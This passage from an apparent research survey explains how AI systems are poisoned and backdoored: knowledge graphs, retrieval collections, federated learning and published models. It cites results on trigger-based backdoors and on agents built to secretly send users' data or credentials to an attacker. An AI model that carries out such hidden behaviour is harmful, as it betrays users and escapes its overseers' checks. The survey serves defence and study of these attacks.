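Attackers who only tried to suppress the right treatment had less success, reducing the share of questions with a correct treatment in the top five from 78% to 68%. The graph links each treatment to 16 diagnoses on average, and Xi and colleagues think these links explain the difference. Among so many true links, a few false ones seem less able to displace a correct answer.

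An attacker may not need permission to edit the graph, because some medical graphs are built by programs that extract relations such as "drug A treats disease B" from millions of papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, studied how a single fake paper could affect such a graph. Their graph, built from 3,818,528 papers, covered 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases, and they trained three common reasoning methods on it.

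The researchers first added one false link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph. This raised the share of promoted drugs that ranked among the ten most relevant for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. Then they had a language model write a fake abstract and mixed it with the real ones, so that the extraction program would create the link. With one fake abstract, 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

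One paper in 3.8 million is a poisoning rate of about 0.00003%, far below anything that worked on language models. Such a low rate is enough because, again, there is little true information to compete with the false claim. Most drugs have no known connection to most diseases, so $n$ in the earlier formula is zero for the claim under attack, and little counteracts the effect of one false link on the drug's vector. The other findings of Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and larger graphs with more kinds of entity were harder to poison. One new link also had less effect on the reasoning method that shares most of its parameters across all links.

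A graph made from preprints, which authors post online before peer review, was easier to poison than one of the same size made from peer-reviewed articles. A strict filter for suspicious links made the attack much less effective, although strict filters also remove more real links. When asked to spot the fake papers, GPT-4 missed 78.2% of them even at its strict setting.

Yang and colleagues never published a fake paper, so they did not measure the chance that a journal, a preprint server or a graph's operators would reject one. A high rank is also only a suggestion. A researcher who follows it up will normally look for the papers behind it, and finding a single obscure abstract should raise doubts. The risk is greater where a program acts on the ranking without human review, or where the graph is used to check a chatbot's answers. In the second case, one fake abstract could help a false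 claim pass the check.

Semantic communication systems also use knowledge graphs, sometimes in the form of an ontology that defines concepts and their relations for all devices on a network. Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, in *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G*, simulated a network in which 15% of the entries in the shared ontology were false. In the worst channel conditions, a standard speech-quality score fell from 3.9 to 1.3, a level at which speech is largely unintelligible.

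That drop is the combined effect of ontology poisoning and two other attacks that ran at the same time. One disturbed the inputs to the encoder, and the other falsified the signals that the network uses to choose routes. Tests of the defence give a rough idea of how much each attack contributed. When Tahenni and colleagues switched on only the component that cleans the ontology, the score rose from 1.3 to 1.4. The component that repairs disturbed messages raised it to 2.3 by itself. Most of the damage to the sound therefore probably didn't come from the poisoned ontology.

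Speech quality is also the wrong way to measure the harm from false facts. The score compares the received sound with the original recording, so it doesn't show whether a false relation in the ontology changed a decision the network made about the message. Measuring how much a poisoned ontology harms authenticity would require poisoning only the ontology and counting how often the receiver gets a different meaning from the one the sender intended.

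### When the system only reads the base

When a chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for the few passages most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. A false passage changes the answer only if it is retrieved and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the other passages or its training data.

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024, met both conditions. They added five false passages per question to collections containing millions of texts, and the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Five texts among millions would probably be too few to change what a model learns in training, but in retrieval they can make up everything the model reads before it answers.

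Later attacks need less material or target more complicated systems. *ToxicRAG* (2026) needs only one passage to do what PoisonedRAG did with five. *KEPo* (2026) attacks systems that turn a collection into a knowledge graph and search the graph. Its success rates ranged from about 42% to 76%, depending on the data and on whether the system searched for particular entities or for summaries of whole topics. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) targets graphs that AI agents consult while they work.

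ToxicRAG and KEPo both present the falsehood as an update, in a passage that treats the older answer as once true and then describes how things have changed. This can lead the model to use the false passage instead of the true ones beside it or what it learned in training. Reviewers can look for passages that describe a change without citing a source, particularly on subjects where nothing else in the collection mentions a change.

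An operator can repair an ordinary collection by deleting the false passage, but in a system like those that KEPo targets, the operator also has to rebuild the part of the graph that came from it. An attack on retrieval works as soon as the search program has indexed the page, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a model's next training run. The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes attacks at the time of use as often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents. This comparison mainly concerns instructions hidden in the retrieved text, but false statements reach the model in the same way.

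AI search engines retrieve from the open web, where anyone can add a page. In June 2026, Underhill's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* reported on researchers who changed AI answers by manipulating public web content. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is the business of getting a brand mentioned in AI answers. The same month, Antipov's *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit") described research in which short comments by ordinary users misled AI search.

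### Campaigns on the open web

Reports of real chatbots repeating planted falsehoods rarely establish whether the falsehood came from search or from training, though the fix depends on which it was. An investigator can test this by switching search off, or by asking the same question of a model whose training ended before the falsehood first appeared. If that model repeats the falsehood, it can't have learned it by training on the planted material.

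The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested in early 2025 that the sites exist mainly to fill the training data of language models, and called this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56.

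Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed the references to data voids, subjects that reliable sites hardly cover, so that a search finds little besides the network's pages.

The difference between a third and 5% may come largely from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was known to spread. The links favour the explanation of Alyukov and colleagues, because a chatbot that links to a recent article has almost certainly just retrieved it. An answer that repeats the claim without a link could come from search or from training, and neither study shows which. Data voids don't rule out grooming either, because when a subject has few reliable pages, a false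 claim ranks high in search and $n$ is also small in the formula for training. The evidence therefore shows an effect on live search but doesn't prove one on training.

A more recent campaign produced a large amount of text on a modest budget. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports within two days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher cited in the column, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The aim was reportedly to prime chatbots to argue for Israel.

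The column warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, where its source disappears. It offers no evidence that this has happened here, but there is enough text to take the possibility seriously. Half a million words are about 670,000 tokens, which is more than the poison that moved Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points before tuning, and about two thirds of what Alber and colleagues used. But those experiments counted only text that had already reached the training set, and all of it supported the same few claims. A hundred reports on a much-discussed conflict would also compete with an enormous amount of other writing. Affecting search is easier, because the site would need only to rank well for a narrow question.

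In 2026 volunteers began to poison AI systems in public. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless, and warns of collateral damage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members coordinated to post a false report that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the report to users who asked whether he was dead. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it regards the posts as satire.

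The dates suggest that the claim reached DuckDuckGo's summary through search, although AdNews writes that the model absorbed it. The posts appeared in June at the earliest, and by 19 August users had seen the false summary and DuckDuckGo had apparently corrected it. Training a model on new web text and releasing it usually takes longer than that, and a learned falsehood would not normally disappear when the search results change. The summary probably relied on the Reddit posts because the president's death never happened, so no reliable source had written about it, and for a few weeks the only pages that described it were false.

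## Model poisoning: corrupted updates and corrupted published models

An attacker who plants false text has to wait for someone to collect it and train on it, but one who submits a corrupted update or tampers with a published model does not. A server that merges a hundred updates can compare them with one another, while someone who downloads a model gets every parameter from a single source and can't make that comparison.

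### Why one update can outweigh ninety-nine

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the standard way of merging updates, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). In each round the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $K$ participants. Participant $k$ takes several gradient steps on its own $n_k$ examples and returns the resulting change in the parameters, $u_k$. The server then computes

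$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k, \qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k,$$

so a participant with twice as many examples has twice the influence.

With 100 participants of equal size, each update has a weight of 1/100. The formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so an attacker can shift the average by 1 unit by sending an update of size 100. An attacker who knows or can guess the other updates can choose the exact result by multiplying the desired average by 100, subtracting the sum of everyone else's updates, and sending the difference.

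The simplest defence is a limit on size, often called norm clipping. The server measures the length $\|u_k\|$ of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a limit $c$:

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|u_k\|}\right).$$

With a limit of 2, the attacker can shift the average by only 0.02 per round, so shifting it by 1 takes at least 50 rounds. Honest participants may also undo part of the shift, because their data pulls the model back. If they remove a share $r$ of the accumulated shift in each round, the shift can never exceed $0.02/r$. At $r = 1\%$, the attacker needs 69 rounds to shift the average by 1. At $r = 5\%$, the shift levels off at 0.4.

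A limit on update size doesn't help if participants can lie about $n_k$. Suppose 99 participants have 1,000 examples each and the attacker claims to have 99,000. The attacker's weight is one half, so an update of size 2, the maximum allowed, shifts the average by 1 in one round. The server has to cap the reported counts or give every participant the same weight.

### The first attacks

Two groups showed in 2018 that oversized updates work on real networks. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues had 100 simulated participants jointly train an image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker trained a copy of the model to label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The attacker then scaled up the difference between this copy and the joint model so that averaging would bring it back to its intended size. One malicious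 participant, selected in one round, could make the joint model perform the attacker's task with 100% accuracy. The effect then faded as honest training continued.

On the image task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and sent scaled updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and could only use data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to make the model predict their chosen word half of the time.

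In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues had ten participants train a classifier for small pictures of clothing. One participant was malicious and tried to make the classifier mistake one particular picture of a sandal for a sneaker. Each participant's update had a weight of one tenth, so the attacker multiplied its own by ten. The joint model made the mistake with high confidence and still learned to classify other pictures. The attacker could also keep its update's accuracy and statistics close to those of honest updates, and the attack got past two of the combining rules described next.

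### Combining rules that resist outliers

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) that no fixed weighted average can tolerate even one malicious participant. They proposed Krum, a rule that selects one update instead of averaging them. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $K$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. It keeps the update with the lowest total. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

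Suppose four honest participants send 8, 10, 11 and 14 for some parameter, and an attacker sends 100. The honest average is 10.75.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $(8+10+11+14+100)/5$ | 28.6 |
| Median | The third of the five values in order | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop 8 and 100, then average 10, 11 and 14 | 11.67 |
| Krum, with $f=1$ | Totals of 13, 5, 10, 25 and 15,317, so keep the second | 10 |

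Krum's total for the value 10, for example, is $1^2+2^2=5$, because its two nearest neighbours are 11 and 8.

All three rules remove most of the attacker's effect. But suppose the 100 comes from an honest hospital, the only one of the five that treats a certain rare disease. The five numbers are the same, so the rules give the same results and the joint model learns almost nothing from that hospital. A rule that uses only the updates can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in the participant's data, which federated learning hides from the server.

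Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) turned this into a lower bound in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. If a share $\delta$ of the participants is malicious and the honest gradients have variance $\zeta^2$ around their mean, no rule can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, even with unlimited training. The guarantees of Yin and colleagues are consistent with this bound because they assume that everyone's data comes from the same distribution. Data from phones and hospitals rarely meets that assumption. For example, a person who types in a minority language sends honest updates that differ from most others.

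*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes another weakness of Krum, which arises in large models. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates scatter around their mean by about 0.001 per parameter. These small differences add up, so two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2\times10^6\times0.001^2}\approx1.41$ apart. An attacker who can guess the honest mean sends it with one parameter changed by 0.9. This update is only about $\sqrt{1+0.81}\approx1.35$ from a typical honest one, closer than honest updates are to each other, so Krum would probably choose it, even though 0.9 is 900 times the normal scatter.

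The median would filter out that change because it is computed separately for each parameter. It is weaker against an attacker who makes a small change in the same direction to every parameter, since each value then falls within the normal range.

Privacy protection can prevent all of these comparisons. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. The server then can't sort or compare individual updates, or measure their size. *RoFL* (2023), by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, partly solves this by having each participant prove cryptographically that its hidden update stays within a size limit. An operator who relies on such a limit should check that the server can verify it, because an attacker can bypass a limit enforced only on the participant's own device.

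### Whether production systems are at risk

By 2022 researchers had published many attacks that defeated these rules, usually in simulations where the attacker controlled a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such results are weak evidence about systems in real use. If a keyboard app trains on a billion phones, an attacker who needs 20% of them has to take over 200 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered about 0.1% a realistic upper limit for the compromised share, and found that at that level simple defences that need little computation, such as a limit on the size of each update, kept the loss of accuracy small.

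The size of the system protects it in a second way, because each round uses only a small sample of the phones. Suppose a server picks 100 of 100,000 phones per round and limits updates to size 2, as in the earlier example. An attacker needs 50 accepted updates to shift the average by 1. The server picks any given phone about once in 1,000 rounds, so an attacker with one phone would need about 50,000 rounds. An attacker with 100 phones, or 0.1% of the total, would need about 500 rounds, and honest training could undo some of the shift in that time. An attacker with 20% of the phones would have about 20 in each round and would need only three rounds.

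In systems run by a few organisations, such as hospitals, a single compromised participant can be a large share of the total, such as 10% if there are ten. Instead of relying on compromised participants being rare, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professional administration make it hard for an outsider to take over the training software. They regard corrupted data as the more realistic threat in these systems.

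Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which trains models on users' phones, so they have knowledge of real deployments but also a stake in the result. A larger limitation is that they studied only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Their result doesn't show that a size limit stops an attack on a few chosen inputs.

Earlier evidence on such attacks was mixed. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, reported that a size limit and a little added noise weakened the attacks without much loss of accuracy. The next year, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded with *Attack of the Tails*, in which the attacker targets inputs that rarely occur in anyone's data. In one test, they made an image classifier mistake aeroplanes in one airline's livery for trucks. Few honest participants had pictures of these planes, so their updates did little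 to oppose the change, and the attacker could stay within the size limit. In the notation used above, $r$ is close to zero for rare inputs, and small shifts accumulate from round to round.

Cao and Gong challenged the 0.1% limit in *MPAF* (2022). They agreed that taking over a large share of real devices was unrealistic, but pointed out that an attacker can register fake ones. Imitating a phone in software costs far less than breaking into a real one. In their simulations, fake participants lowered the joint model's accuracy considerably, even when the server limited the size of updates or used one of the standard combining rules. The realistic share of attackers therefore depends on how the operator admits participants. An operator that accepts updates from any program that uses its protocol can't assume that attackers make up at most 0.1% of participants, while one that checks for genuine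 hardware has more reason to.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) noticed that many earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves because the malicious updates pointed in different directions from round to round. Their attackers agree on one direction and keep to it, like the attacker in the 50-round example, and need no knowledge of the honest participants' data or updates. The attack defeated eight defences on five datasets. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) found that two older aggregation rules, the median and the trimmed mean, resisted attacks much better if the server first added its own synthetic updates to the ones it had received.

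None of these studies attacked a system in real use, so the claim that large production systems are fairly safe against general damage still stands, as long as the operator controls who can join. The newer evidence is less reassuring for small groups. In the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), three participants out of ten seriously damaged one class just by changing labels, without sending oversized updates. Boudou and colleagues' theorem also concerns groups where a third or more of the members are malicious. That would take four hospitals in a group of ten, but hundreds of millions of phones in a system with a billion.

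Semantic communication probably resembles the hospital case more than the phone case, because only a limited number of edge servers retrain the shared model. Meng and colleagues list a separate threat after training, when these servers exchange slices of the finished model and an attacker can forge one. A robust combining rule can't stop a forged slice, because the receiving server installs it without any averaging.

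### What it costs to alter a published model

Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in the same position as that receiving server. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that people can modify and redistribute open-weight models, whose parameters are public, without limit. An attacker only needs the altered model to look normal and attract users, and doesn't have to outvote honest participants or stay under a size limit.

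Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in a test that took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). She lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* ("AI poisoning is frighteningly cheap") (TechNews, 2026).

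*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, describing experiments by Paxton-Fear. She first used additional training to change a model's coding style. The model kept the new style even when she told it to return to the old one. She then trained it on ten examples of code with a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the computer running the code. The model began to write this flaw regularly, including in response to new requests and in subject areas the examples hadn't covered. Larger models were easier to change than small ones.

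Paxton-Fear's ten examples aren't directly comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. She controlled all of the additional training, while the 250 documents were mixed into an ordinary training corpus and had to work despite everything else in it. The hour and the 100 dollars also don't cover the attacker's harder task of persuading people to use the model. Antipov calls the result a backdoor, although a flaw that appears in response to all kinds of requests doesn't seem to depend on a trigger. An operator could find such a flaw by having the model write ordinary code and running a security scanner over it.

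David Kaplan, who works on AI security at the company Origin, tested a model that would be harder to catch. Antipov writes that it behaved normally until someone used it for drug development, then sent the user's data out through an email tool without notifying the user. Scanning the model's ordinary output would reveal nothing, because the harm comes from an action it takes only when working on drug development.

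### Editing a few neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus that, unlike Paxton-Fear's method, needs no retraining. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that it makes an agent execute an attacker's command when a particular trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough.

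Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, calls the edited neurons dormant. A neuron's contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. If the activation stays near zero on ordinary inputs, somebody can change those weights without changing the model's behaviour on those inputs. The usual benchmarks would show no difference between the original and the altered model.

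The edit is also tiny. In a typical language model with 8 billion parameters, ten neurons have roughly 120,000 weights, or 0.0015% of the total. Han and colleagues changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant their medical falsehoods, a share several hundred times as large. Even a small edit can still be detected, though. Microsoft also found that agents based on frontier models could identify the abnormal weights. An auditor who has the original file can find exactly which parameters changed without an agent, by subtracting one set from the other.

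### Coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself, so poisoning it can give an attacker control of the developer's computer, whereas a poisoned chatbot gives bad answers that a person may or may not act on. Writing for Microsoft two days after the Lazarus announcement, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the victim's machine.

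Both attacks enter during post-training. The developer either trains a sound model on someone else's poisoned examples or downloads a checkpoint that is already poisoned. A developer who publishes an agent trained on poisoned examples also passes the poison on to everyone who builds on it. Post-training data can also come from sources that people don't usually think of as datasets. Developers increasingly train a cheaper model on recordings of a strong model working on live websites, so a hostile web page can end up in the training data.

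A poisoned model can still perform well in general. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes poisoned code models that write insecure code only when the user's own code follows a certain formatting style. With that trigger present, they did so 95% of the time, and their normal performance barely changed. Common editor plugins apply such formatting automatically, so a developer can trigger the behaviour without the attacker's help. Additional safety training didn't remove it. Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) had already drawn attention to BadSeek, an open model that its maker trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

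### How likely a poisoned download is

All of these cases are demonstrations. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence, as of July 2026, that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. According to the same article, nobody can reliably detect backdoors, particularly ones aimed at a specific user, so a poisoned model could be in use without anyone knowing. Semgrep sells security tools, so reporting no known case goes against its commercial interest, which makes that finding fairly credible.

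The better-known cases of poisoned models in public repositories were also tests. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from that of the real publisher, EleutherAI. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. This proves that the repository would accept such a model, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the method. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* nevertheless cites PoisonGPT as proof that the attack has already happened in the wild.

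The risk also depends on which models people download. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the parameters to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Comparing these models with the originals is much less useful, because they all differ by design and a malicious change could hide among the advertised ones.

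### What a hash or a signature proves

Publishers can provide hashes, or digital fingerprints, for model files as well as for pictures. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded model's hash matches that of the original release, its parameters are identical. Comparing hashes therefore detects any edit to the file, even one that alters ten neurons and leaves every benchmark score unchanged, but it cannot detect problems that were already in the original.

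A digital signature also links the file to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. It would not have alerted a careless user to PoisonGPT, because the owner of the misspelled account could have added a valid signature under that name.

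| Check | What a match proves | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash shown on the download page | The file arrived as the page describes it | An attacker who controls the page and replaces both file and hash |
| Hash recorded from a trusted release | The file is identical to that release | Poison that was already in the release |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the key approved the file | A dishonest publisher, a stolen key, or an honest publisher who trained on poison |
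| Signed record of data and training steps | The publisher stands by this account of how the model was made | A false account, or poison in the listed data |

Semgrep and one of its critics disagree mainly about how much protection these checks offer. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a maliciously retrained model is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect users who have set their systems to use only the original release. It adds that open weights allow such a check, whereas a company that serves a closed model over the internet can replace it without telling anyone. Both points are right for someone who uses an official release unchanged, but a hash check doesn't protect a user who wants one of the 9,000 edited models, for which no trusted hash exists, or anyone whose official release was poisoned during training.

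Semgrep compares the last case with a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly inserted a backdoor into what it compiled, including new versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code. flyingpenguin replies that independent reproduction solved this problem for compilers, and that the equivalent for AI would be to retrain a model from documented data and compare the two models. That requires open data as well as open weights, and the money to repeat the training. Large training runs rarely produce bit-for-bit identical parameters, so an auditor would have to compare the models' behavior instead of their hashes. The comparison would also miss any poison in the documented data, because both models would have learned it.

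A hash also protects an operator only if the system checks it against the file it loads. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that security researchers disclosed in September 2026 in four leading coding agents. The agents let users pin a plugin to a reviewed version by its hash, but never verified that the code they installed matched that version. A model loader can have the same flaw. An operator can test for it by changing one byte in a copy of an approved model file and trying to load the copy. If it loads normally, the system is not checking the hash.

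## Backdoors: hidden behaviour set off by a trigger

Hash checks can't detect a backdoor that formed during a model's original training, so it matters how such backdoors form and how much poisoned data they require.

### How a model learns the link

Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, and an attacker wants a yellow sticker to make it take the first for the second. The classifier computes a score $z$ and turns it into a probability $p$ that the picture shows a speed limit sign:

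$$z = a + v\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the picture contains the sticker and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the weight the classifier gives to the sticker, and $a$ is the score from the rest of the picture. If an ordinary stop sign has $a=-4$, then $p$ is about 2%. Before the attack $v$ is zero, so the sticker doesn't change $p$.

The attacker adds photographs of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". If $y$ is 1 for that label and 0 for "stop", the slopes of the usual loss are

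$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (p-y)\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = p-y.$$

A photograph without a sticker has $t=0$, so only the poisoned photographs change $v$, and they all increase it. Once $v$ reaches 8, a stop sign with a sticker scores $+4$, and the classifier gives a 98% probability that it is a speed limit sign. A stop sign without a sticker still scores $-4$.

The second slope shows why the attacker depends on clean data. The poisoned photographs also push $a$ up, which would make the classifier misread every stop sign, but the clean photographs push it back down. If there are too few clean photographs, the classifier also misreads stop signs without the trigger, which exposes the attack.

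The toy model also suggests how much poison an attacker needs. Suppose training makes one pass through $N$ examples, $k$ of them poisoned, in batches of $s$. That takes $N/s$ steps, and poison makes up $k/N$ of an average batch. While $p$ is still close to zero, the total push on $v$ is about

$$\eta\cdot\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{s} = \frac{\eta k}{s},$$

and $N$ cancels. More clean data means less poison in each step, but also proportionally more steps. False facts behave differently because true statements about the same bridge compete with the false year, whereas hardly any clean text contains a rare trigger. Real networks are less tidy than this. The parameters that store the link also serve other purposes, so clean training can slowly wear it down.

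### Planting once, repeatedly or in pieces

In joint training, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a single round or add a little in every round. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one with a single update, but honest training then weakened it. Suppose honest training removes 2% of $v$ per round. If a one-time attacker raises $v$ to 8, it falls to 4 after about 35 rounds, and the classifier is then undecided about a stop sign with a sticker. If an attacker instead adds 0.1 in every round, $v$ levels off at $0.1/0.02 = 5$, which keeps the backdoor working for as long as the attacker takes part. A one-time attack therefore does most harm shortly before release, so the last rounds deserve the closest check.

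Several participants can also split a trigger between them. Suppose one teaches the joint model that a sticker on the left of a sign adds 3 to the score, and another does the same for one on the right. A stop sign with only one sticker scores $-1$, and the classifier still gets it right. With both stickers it scores $+2$, and the classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 88%. A server that tests each participant's contribution separately would find only a weak effect, so it also has to test the merged model on combinations of stickers.

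A single attacker can split a trigger within one input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues that placed several triggers in different parts of a prompt, such as the instruction and the accompanying text.

### 250 documents at every size

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of data needed to poison a language model as a percentage of its training data. If that percentage were the same for all models, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned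 documents at random positions in the training data, and repeated the training three times for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team then had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, and it is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

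The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

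Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In the second setting, they fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

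In the Pythia experiment, the model kept writing English when the team gave it a trigger that looked similar to the real one, so an auditor who guesses a trigger almost correctly may see nothing unusual.

These experiments tested only two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and changing language, and the largest model was small by current standards. The Pythia backdoor faded slowly during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, but three cases were too few to establish a rule. The team didn't put the 72 models through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished chatbot would still have the backdoor.

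Earlier evidence on that point comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which introduced the gibberish attack. The attack's backdoor survived two kinds of clean post-training, one on example conversations and one on pairs of better and worse answers. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. But the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, more than 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

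### The count depends on the behaviour

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned examples were enough to teach models to answer "Sure" to a request containing the trigger. This held for fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After writing "Sure", many of the models complied with harmful requests, although the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote nothing more.

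A more complicated behaviour took much more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to do its normal work and also to upload the user's credentials once the date it was given reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as working if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about the effect of poison's share of the data than those of Souly and colleagues, who tested a hundredfold range.

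Chance also played a large part near the threshold. In one group of four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were almost identical, so an operator can't tell from the training curve whether a backdoor has formed.

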